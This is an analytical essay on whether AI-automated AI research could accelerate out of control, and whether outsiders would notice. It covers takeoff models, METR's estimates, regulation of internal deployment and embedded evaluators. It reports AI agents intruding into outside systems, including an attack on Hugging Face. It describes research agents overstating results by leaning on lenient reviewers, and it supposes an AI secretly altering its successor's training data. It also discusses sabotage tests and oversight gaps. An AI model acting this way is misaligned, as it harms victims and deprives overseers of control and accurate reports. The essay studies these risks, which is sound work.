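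Toby Ord reads the scores differently, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence that isn't public. The speedup also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

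An earlier change in the trend suggests that AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models best fit three measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Reasoning models arrived alongside more reinforcement learning and inference compute, so the faster trend could have come from new methods.

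However, the effect of a one-time boost to research should fade as ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ and β in the growth equation are both 1 and research inputs normally grow threefold a year. Suddenly tripling research effort would triple the pace of software progress, but the pace would fall to 1.6 times the old one after six months and 1.3 times after a year. This supports METR's view that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the speedup but would not explain why it has lasted. A steadily growing contribution from AI would explain that better.

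### A loop at half strength

A doubled pace does not mean that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, because Anthropic's supply of chips has kept growing. Suppose that growth in outside inputs produces one unit of progress. The loop adds S units, which then add S² more, and so on. Once these effects have worked through, the total pace is

1 + S + S² + … = 1/(1 − S)

as long as S is below 1. A loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself can therefore double the pace of progress.

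Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who expects very rapid AI progress, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop is much weaker than that. He estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong and that the data need to be better. If he measures strength on the same scale, his estimate puts S between 0.1 and 0.2. The table compares this with the other estimates, assuming that the loop explains the whole speedup.

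| Estimate | Pace, compared with no loop | Strength of the loop, S |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| METR, low end | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| METR, best guess | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fourfold staff estimate, with r at 1 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| METR, high end | 3 | 0.67 |

METR's best guess is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, although some of the agreement may be luck. If AI caused only 80 percent of the speedup, S would be about 0.44. If recent models have not yet had their full effect, S could be higher than the current pace suggests. Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's unless most of the speedup came from something other than AI.

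None of these estimates puts the loop above the threshold, but a loop below it could still be dangerous. The pace would be twice what it would be without the loop at S = 0.5, four times at 0.75, and ten times at 0.9, even though the loop could not sustain itself at any of these values. The acceleration would depend on growth in chips and other outside inputs, so limiting that growth could slow it down.

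### Apples within reach

Whether S keeps rising depends partly on whether AI systems can find more than easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples. A person can eventually reach every apple on the tree. A robot picks faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If q is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

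q × e^(−H − G) + (1 − q) × e^(−H)

where H and G are the amounts of human and robot searching, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. Suppose q is 0.4 and no person has picked anything. With G at 3, the robot takes 95 percent of the apples it can reach and leaves 62 percent of all the apples on the tree. Doubling its effort still leaves 60 percent.

An AI agent might do as much as a person does in a week, but running it again would not produce a second week's work. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, that an agent contributes somewhere between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. A company would do best to use agents first and then return to human researchers. When a better model arrives, it can find improvements that earlier models could not, so progress comes in jumps. These jumps might look like a smooth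 trend, since companies release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to try.

The examples that Cunningham and Shetty collect mostly fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, reducing training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public competition to speed up NanoGPT, one human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced training time by 21 percent, while two of the AI contributions reduced it by about 1 percent each.

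In the model, acceleration can sustain itself if enough apples hang just above the robot's current reach. Suppose one generation of AI extends its reach by 10 centimeters, and the apples it finds there extend the next generation's reach by 12. If that pattern continues, each gain is larger than the last. If the second gain is only 8 centimeters and later gains shrink at the same rate, the total gain cannot exceed 50 centimeters. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at tasks with quick feedback, such as improving prompts, than at designing the main stage of training, where testing a change is expensive.

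METR's findings at Anthropic only partly fit the model. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which the model leaves out. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A steady supply of better AI models could also hide the point at which each one runs out of easy improvements.

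### Two rejected papers

Much of AI research lacks the clear scores that optimization problems have. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not find the answers online. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' results.

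Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and extra credits for chips. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticized weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing that made the findings unclear.

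Some of the agents' initial ideas impressed the reviewers. But according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the research team, the agents dropped these ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed direction. When automated reviewers found serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of running better experiments. Both agents stopped before the deadline with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

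Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team's leaders are also well-known skeptics of an intelligence explosion, though they recruited colleagues who disagree with them. Some of the failures, such as stopping early, might disappear with better software for managing the agents. The results are also weak evidence about the unreleased models that METR examined. They are better evidence that Opus 4.8 could not replace a researcher than that it could not help one, since a researcher could have taken the agents' promising ideas and tested them properly.

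On October 9, 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." The "not yet" is compatible with METR's finding a month later, since AI can double the pace of research well before it can do all of it. The warning about AI's own claims also fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automated reviewers and cited it in their final reports.

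### Measurements that could decide it

The clearest sign that the loop had crossed the threshold would be progress that kept accelerating after staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Progress would then slow down if S were 0.5 and speed up if it were 1.18, the value that the fourfold staff estimate and tenfold algorithmic progress together imply. No leading company has stopped adding chips for long enough to show which would happen.

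A company could also measure u with a randomized trial. It would give some teams an older model and others a newer one, with the same chips and staff, and compare their progress. A 15 percent difference between models one point apart would be hard to detect, but between models five points apart, the threshold corresponds to slightly more than twice as much research. Such a trial would avoid relying on employees' estimates of their own productivity, though it would have to run long enough to include slow experiments as well as quick coding tasks.

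To test the apple-picking model, researchers could let each generation of agents improve the training of the next without human help. If each generation produced a larger gain than the last on the same budget, the agents' part of the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how much research spending goes to running AI researchers, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. These figures would narrow the estimates of r and u.

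Benchmark scores alone can't yet show how strong the loop is. A doubled pace of progress could be the steady result of a loop at half strength, an early stage of a loop that is still strengthening, or partly the effect of one large training run. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's wider abilities. The index could also miss some progress, since improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

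## Whether a slower loop would make loss of control gradual

The economic models can't show by themselves that any loss of control would be gradual if a lack of chips, slow experiments or hard-to-automate tasks held back automated research. They describe how fast AI improves, not whether people can still correct it. "Gradual" also has three meanings here, and a bottleneck may make loss of control gradual in one sense but not the others.

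### Continuous, slow and dispersed

Progress is continuous when each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last. It is slow, in the sense that matters for safety, when governments, companies and researchers have time to respond to one change before the next arrives. It is dispersed when many firms and sectors gain new abilities at about the same time, so none pulls far ahead.

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI having little influence on the world to AI having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world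 output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so a takeoff can be slow by this definition and still be faster than anything in economic history. On Bostrom's scale it would probably count as moderate.

Even steady technical progress can fail Christiano's test. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI may have little effect on total output until it is about to dominate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the economy driven by AI starts at 1 percent the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. The whole economy grows by about 6 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third and 113 percent in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, late in the third year, output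 is only about two-thirds higher than it was four years earlier.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still dangerous to ski. He was reviewing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

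### What more time would buy

Christiano argues that progress will be continuous because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that version will already transform the economy and military power. In his view, the world will already be changing wildly when the most dangerous systems arrive, so continuity doesn't mean less change. People would have some time to test different approaches to safety, but probably only a few years, and they could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

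This argument doesn't depend on bottlenecks, but bottlenecks would give people more time to study the intermediate systems. In the two invented cases from the growth equation, if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the fifth takes less than three months when r is 1.6 and almost fourteen months when r is 0.63.

Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a slow takeoff, systems well short of general human ability would already show alignment problems, such as pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Companies would then work on these problems themselves. A weak system that tries and fails to deceive its developers gives them an example to study, and they can still retrain it or switch it off. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable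 than time before it. If so, a chip shortage that slows progress after automation is especially useful, because it gives researchers more time when they can study the relevant systems directly.

Slower progress also helps rivals and defenders keep up. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmaneuver everyone else. They cite a finding that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading company sped up to 5.7 times today's pace and stayed four months ahead, its lead would equal almost two years of progress at today's pace. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while defenders have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

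Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped to lead the shadow evaluations, expect a much slower transformation, with AI's largest effects taking decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed the world. Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, early adoption, and the adaptation of people and organizations. Faster AI research speeds up invention, but a hospital still has to decide whether to buy a product, then train its staff and change how they work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they reject the idea that AI will have sudden effects once it crosses a capability threshold.

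Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to research. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they and their colleagues write that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts AI can do would speed up overall progress only a little. Some bottlenecks may be invisible until progress reaches them. For example, few people saw how important power supplies would be before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress on tasks with easily checked results, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not an explosion.

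In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) gives another reason to expect slow adoption. Sectors with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger share of the economy, and many of them are run or subsidized by governments. He doubts that these sectors will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

Slow adoption protects well against dangers that depend on widespread use, but less well against a system that escapes control inside the company that built it, because that company can use it immediately. *AI is not normal technology* argues more broadly that gradual effects at first would not imply that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

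### A year of progress in 64 days

Even with a ceiling on the speedup, AI can progress faster than institutions can respond. At 5.7 times today's pace, the limit implied by the manufacturing estimate, a year's worth of software progress at today's pace would take about 64 days. If a law took two years to pass, software would make more than eleven years' worth of progress in that time. Overall AI progress would be slower. If software supplies half of it and the stock of chips stays fixed, a year's worth would take a little over four months, which is still much less time than most legislatures need to act.

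Cunningham and colleagues list several ways speed itself could do harm. For example, workers may find it harder to adjust, as some economists think they did when Chinese imports surged. Officials might also temporarily gain more power and use it to take over institutions that would normally restrain them.

The skeptics can reply that such a pace wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. In the earlier worked example with the same ceiling, the first three doublings of efficiency took eight months instead of eighteen, and progress soon became slower than it is today. Regulators who had been keeping up would be about ten months behind by the end of the burst, which is a serious problem but a much smaller one than being nine years behind.

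However, this reply assumes that the company gets no more compute for experiments. In the formula behind the ceiling, doubling that compute doubles the ceiling, from 5.7 to 11.4 times today's pace. A company that kept adding chips could therefore keep the burst going for longer.

This dependence on chips gives governments a way to slow progress. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to pause particular AI workloads in data centers, and considering limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments would have to prepare such measures in advance, since a burst could be over before they agreed on any. Local opposition can already stop new construction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But blocking new data centers wouldn't stop a burst on chips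 a company already owned.

### Spurts and stalls

Progress could also alternate between growth spurts and stalls. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are likely because AI will probably help much more with some parts of building a model than with others. A spurt can end because of a bottleneck, as in their earlier example, or because the part that AI improves reaches its own limit. Software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, for instance, can become at most twice as efficient. Progress can speed up again once AI starts to improve whatever is holding it back.

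Average speed is a poor measure of danger in that case. Suppose a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in six at today's pace, and then makes none for two years. Its average pace is only twice today's, but in the first year its safety researchers have to deal with systems that improve six times as fast as today's.

A skeptic can answer that the stall, unlike a steady acceleration, gives the researchers two years to examine what the spurt produced. That is an advantage if the systems can still be corrected when the spurt ends. But the researchers wouldn't know how long the stall would last, and the company would probably keep using its new systems in the meantime.

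Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a related objection to Christiano. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that progress can look smooth in retrospect, when people know what to measure, even if it did not look smooth at the time.

### The bottleneck that companies can remove

People could lose control without any acceleration if they stopped understanding the research that AI did for them. Weak links may not prevent this, even if they keep people involved in necessary tasks. Human review is itself a weak link, and a company can drop it far more easily than it can overcome a shortage of chips.

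As AI speeds up the rest of model development, a company gains more by cutting human review. Suppose a company needs twelve months to develop a model, including one month of safety checks by people. If AI makes the other eleven months of work ten times faster, the whole process takes 2.1 months. Skipping the checks would once have saved 8 percent of the time, but now it would save 48 percent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect such pressure throughout the economy, and expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. They also expect firms and individuals to invest less in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can replace them. In AI research, this could leave fewer people able to judge the work of automated researchers.

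The people who remained would also have far more work to keep track of. In the earlier weak-link example, people still did 5 percent of research tasks, but total research effort could reach 400 times what they could supply alone, so they could understand very little of the research even though it still depended on them.

Small steps may also make people less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where the moment of danger is clear and people can demand a convincing safety argument beforehand. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each step without evaluating the risk carefully. The essay bases this on very few examples, and a government could require regular evaluations even without an obvious threshold. But it is a reason to doubt that continuous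 progress is always safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will stay in charge and that controlling AI will become a growing part of their jobs. Benjamin Jones's point that new tools create new work for people supports this view. An ordinary pace of progress would leave time to train the people needed, and companies have commercial reasons to supervise unreliable systems. Those reasons could weaken once a system does well at everything customers can observe, even if nobody understands the choices it makes when it helps build its successor.

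### Losing control through the economy

If Erdil and Barnett are right that automating the whole economy matters more than automating research, people might lose control through the economy instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in capability and without AI systems working together to seize power.

In their account, economies and governments serve human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, such as by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Both also depend on human work, so they can't neglect people's needs indefinitely. AI that replaced most workers would weaken both safeguards. Workers would have less money to spend and little to gain from striking, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to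 influence laws and public opinion, which would help them automate more.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Wages now make up about 60 percent of American GDP. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while that share falls to 6 percent. Total wages double, so workers are better off, but the share of output they can buy with their wages is a tenth of what it was. At 30 percent growth a year, this would take about eleven years, and people might see mostly prosperity. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities, even though the economy is wealthy.

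*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If a bottleneck stopped progress while AI still needed people for important work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Weak links, the tasks that AI can't do, could even strengthen their position. As those tasks took up more of total cost, labor's share of income might not fall much until AI could do nearly everything. Some of that income could instead go to the owners of chips or land, if those were scarcer than labor.

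Cowen's slow sectors are another partial defense. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who don't, but a public school or government office faces much less competition than a private company. It could keep human staff for years after AI became cheaper, as long as voters still had enough influence to insist on it.

These replies are strongest while some essential work still needs people. Skeptics who expect AI to automate the whole economy, as Erdil and Barnett do, can't rely on people remaining necessary in the long run. Their argument shifts the focus from a sudden loss of control inside one company to a slow one across society, which it makes more plausible.

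Even a slow decline might end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

### What each bottleneck makes gradual

None of the bottleneck arguments supports all three senses of "gradual".

| Argument | Continuous? | Slow enough for institutions? | Dispersed? |
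|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits research | Partly: it caps the pace but allows an initial surge | Partly: a burst could be fast, but short if chips stay fixed | No: it favors the companies with the most chips |
| Experiments and training take time | No: each new model could be a larger jump | Partly: new models arrive months apart | Little effect |
| Weak links hold back research | Yes at first, but perhaps not when the last tasks fall | Yes, while people keep a large share of tasks | Little effect |
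| Broad automation matters most | Probably: automation spreads in waves | Unclear: estimates run from a few years to decades | Yes, but control could erode in many sectors at once |

A limit on compute would stop a company with excellent algorithms but few chips from pulling far ahead, but it wouldn't spread power widely. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest computing systems, and they would have the best chance of keeping up with each other.

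Long training runs make progress less continuous because, as Forethought pointed out, research continues while a model trains and the next model can include all of it. If research were ten times faster, safety researchers would still have a few months to study each model, but the jump to the next model would be much larger.

Weak links could delay most of the acceleration until near the end. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of all research tasks each year, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and neither AI labor nor compute runs short. When people still do half the tasks, research effort can be up to 4 times what they could supply alone. Two years later the limit is 11 times, and two years after that it is 100 times. The following year, AI takes over the last human tasks and the limit disappears. A shortage of compute would make this surge smaller. Without one, people could see only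 modest gains for years and have little warning of how quickly research would speed up at the end.

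## Whether outsiders would see it coming

How quickly a change happens doesn't determine whether outsiders will notice it. If AI systems gradually took over a company's research, progress might speed up over several years without outsiders noticing. A crash program to build power plants and chip factories, by contrast, would be obvious within months. Even if skeptics are right that automated research would speed up slowly, they need a separate reason to think that governments and the public would have warning.

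### What the compute argument implies

Outsiders would be more likely to notice the automation of AI research if better AI always needs more chips. A company would have to order the chips, find electricity for them and raise the money, so its suppliers and lenders would know. If better software is enough, the company can use the chips it already has. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest research systems internally first, so substantial automation "could occur without external visibility". The first public sign might then be an accident or the release of a far more capable model.

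How much warning outsiders should expect depends on how strongly compute limits software progress. Even Anson Ho, who expects compute to be a strong limit, doesn't rule out an enormous improvement in software within a year. Such an improvement would consist of better code, data and training methods, which satellite photographs wouldn't show.

Skeptics could be right about compute and still be surprised. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, efficiency doubled three times in eight months without any new chips. A company can also increase its research compute without new chips by moving some from serving customers to research. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of its chips served customers and 40 percent did research, moving half of the customers' chips to research would raise research compute by 75 percent.

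Outsiders also can't tell from construction how strong the loop is. Two companies could buy the same chips every year, yet one could progress five times as fast because its loop has 90% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, while the other's has 50%.

### What anyone can check

Data centers are the hardest sign to hide, because they take years to plan and build and use a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't see what the chips inside are doing. A company can use the same building to answer customers' questions one week and to run automated AI researchers the next. Companies may build quickly only because they have more customers, and research doesn't necessarily slow when construction pauses.

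Chip sales have a similar weakness, because one company can increase its share of the world's AI chips without changing the total. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single growing company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, so prices might not reveal its growth either.

Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI research is speeding up, because it depends on what customers will pay for. A company whose AI improved only at research would earn little extra, and a company that kept its best model to itself would earn nothing from selling it. If a company moved chips from customers to research, its revenue could fall as its research sped up. Revenue also understates how useful AI already is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the answers implied benefits well above what the companies earn.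 Spending is also a poor guide, because most of the money comes from investors betting on what AI might do later.

Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but the public can test only the models that companies release, which lag behind the ones they use internally. The same delay leaves a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. Suppose a company uses each model for research for three months before releasing it. At the start of the earlier 17-month calculation, in which the pace of progress rises tenfold, the public model would be less than one doubling of efficiency behind the internal one. By the end, it would be almost four doublings behind, or roughly fourteenfold.

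Scores can also mislead when a test has become too easy or its questions have leaked into the training data. And if only narrow capabilities accelerate, the signs will conflict. An observer might conclude from mathematics scores that AI was about to transform everything, but see nothing unusual in employment and productivity figures.

Still, public data can be useful. Karthik Tadepalli used them to check METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, and they supported it. But METR published that estimate about a year after the faster trend began. Some delay is unavoidable, because it takes months of data to distinguish a lasting change from the effect of one large training run.

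### Fourteen measurements

Companies could report much of what outsiders can't observe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measurements of how far automation has gone, how fast AI is improving and how well people oversee the research. (Chan is also the first author of the warning about an intelligence explosion.) For one measurement, a company would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled copy of its research environment, then count how often its safeguards catch the system. Another would use software to record how researchers divide their time between doing research and checking AI's work.

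Some of this information is commercially sensitive. For four of the measurements, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry.

| Measurement | What an increase could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Companies rely on AI for judgment as well as code | Staff may play down AI's role |
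| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The research needs closer oversight | Systems may hide attempts, or may have misunderstood instructions |
| Share of compute that runs AI systems inside the company | AI does more of the research | Other uses of compute may have become more efficient |
| Compute's share of research spending | Chips are replacing staff | Training runs may have grown, or chips may have become more expensive |

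The last measurement is the easiest to calculate, but it means little by itself. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, so compute's share is 80 percent. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.35, the same compute costs about $5.9 billion and its share drops to 75 percent. That drop would look like less automation, even though the research had not changed.

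Counting researchers could be misleading too. If AI does most tasks but still needs people for a few, those people become more valuable, and a company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs none.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measurements would show automation only after it had happened. They also warn that automating the last human task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measurements. In the earlier weak-link example, automating the last tenth of tasks removed the limit on research effort altogether, but on a chart of tasks automated it would look the same as any other tenth.

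Cunningham and colleagues want data for the more specific purpose of calculating how strong the loop is. They ask for figures on training compute, the cost of running AI researchers, how companies divide the rest of their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Some of this could come from sources other than the AI developers. Companies that sell training data, for instance, could help outsiders estimate how much developers spend on it.

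Even total research spending is hard to interpret without prices. Suppose spending doubles in a year while algorithmic efficiency triples. If outsiders treat spending as research effort, they get an r of ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6. But if two-thirds of the money buys compute, which has become 1.35 times cheaper, and other prices stay the same, research effort has really grown by a factor of

2 × 1.35^(2/3) ≈ 2.4

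That lowers r to about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish a price index along with their spending. No existing index suits a business in which chips rapidly get cheaper but wages do not.

In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say the companies released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. Because reporting is voluntary, the companies also choose which figures to publish. A company might understate how much it had automated if it feared regulation, or overstate it to attract investors.

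### What the law requires

Laws could require reporting, but most rules for advanced AI focus on models that companies sell or release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how several laws and proposals treat models that companies use only internally. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as they stood in January 2026.

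| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the rules cover internal use? | When a company uses a model "extensively", a term the law leaves undefined | Same as California | Probably when a company puts a model to work in its own systems, though this is untested |
| What do regulators routinely receive? | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | Same as California | Mainly a general description of safety procedures |
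| Who decides whether a model has changed enough to require an update? | The company | The company | The company |
| How soon must a company report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Reporting is required even for unreleased models |

The two American laws require companies to provide summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither gives regulators an independent way to check what companies tell them. In Europe, companies must give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, so a company that uses a model only for its own research may never have to write one.

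Regulators may also need information about a system to establish that they have the power to ask for that information. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register. Regulators then know which companies to watch, but not what systems those companies run internally.

Another gap is that small changes can go unreported. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then trains it a little further every day. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. The quarterly summary would eventually cover it, but at 5.7 times today's pace, three months would contain about 17 months' worth of software progress.

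These rules also mostly address danger rather than speed. A company could describe its safety procedures accurately and report every incident without telling a regulator that its research was going five times as fast as the year before. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the relevant figures and having independent evaluators test systems before companies use them internally.

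Employees are the other likely source of early warning. California protects those who report concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had taken over the search for better algorithms might not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders gained more access in late 2026, but only with the companies' consent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House document in September, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

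Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company announced on October 15 that six METR employees had desks in its offices and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company can remove certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

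METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower reviews and need its permission to publish. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

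OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. They can publish what they learn from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

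Such conversations may already have become harder. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, but if other employees believe it, they may be less willing to talk.

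Embedded evaluators could notice a research loop much earlier than anyone reading benchmark scores, if they were looking for one. Apollo's assignment is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it, not to measure how fast research is going. METR has studied the pace of research at Anthropic, but the company regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and Cunningham and colleagues need some of those details to estimate the loop's strength. METR's staff might therefore learn that the loop had crossed the threshold and be able to publish that conclusion, but not the figures others would need to check it.

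Researchers told NPR that evaluations often can't predict how AI systems will behave outside the tests, especially when many systems work together. Measuring the pace of research should be easier, since much of it is accounting. But the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't reveal a loop of AI-automated research at Google, at Meta or in another country.

### How long companies took to notice

A company can take days to find out what its own systems have done. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, 2026, and ended two days later. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report on the incident.

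A June intrusion into an Australian government portal took longer to come to light. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests that went back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30.

A legal deadline of 72 hours or 15 days can't shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. If research ran 5.7 times faster than it does now, a two-month delay would cover almost a year of software progress at today's pace.

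However, these delays are poor evidence about how soon anyone would notice a research loop. The companies had not intended the intrusions, whereas automating research is a goal that OpenAI and Anthropic announce publicly and track with their own measurements. Their managers would probably know within weeks if research had become several times faster, but the three cases provide little evidence about whether they would tell anyone.

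Outsiders had one advantage in July that they would lack with a research loop, which is that the attack had a victim. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Faster research inside a company harms nobody outside it at first, so outsiders have no reason to investigate.

The delays are more relevant to what could go wrong within a loop. If an AI doing research altered its successor's training data without permission, the company would have to discover something it had not ordered, as it did with the intrusions, but without an outside company like Hugging Face to raise the alarm.
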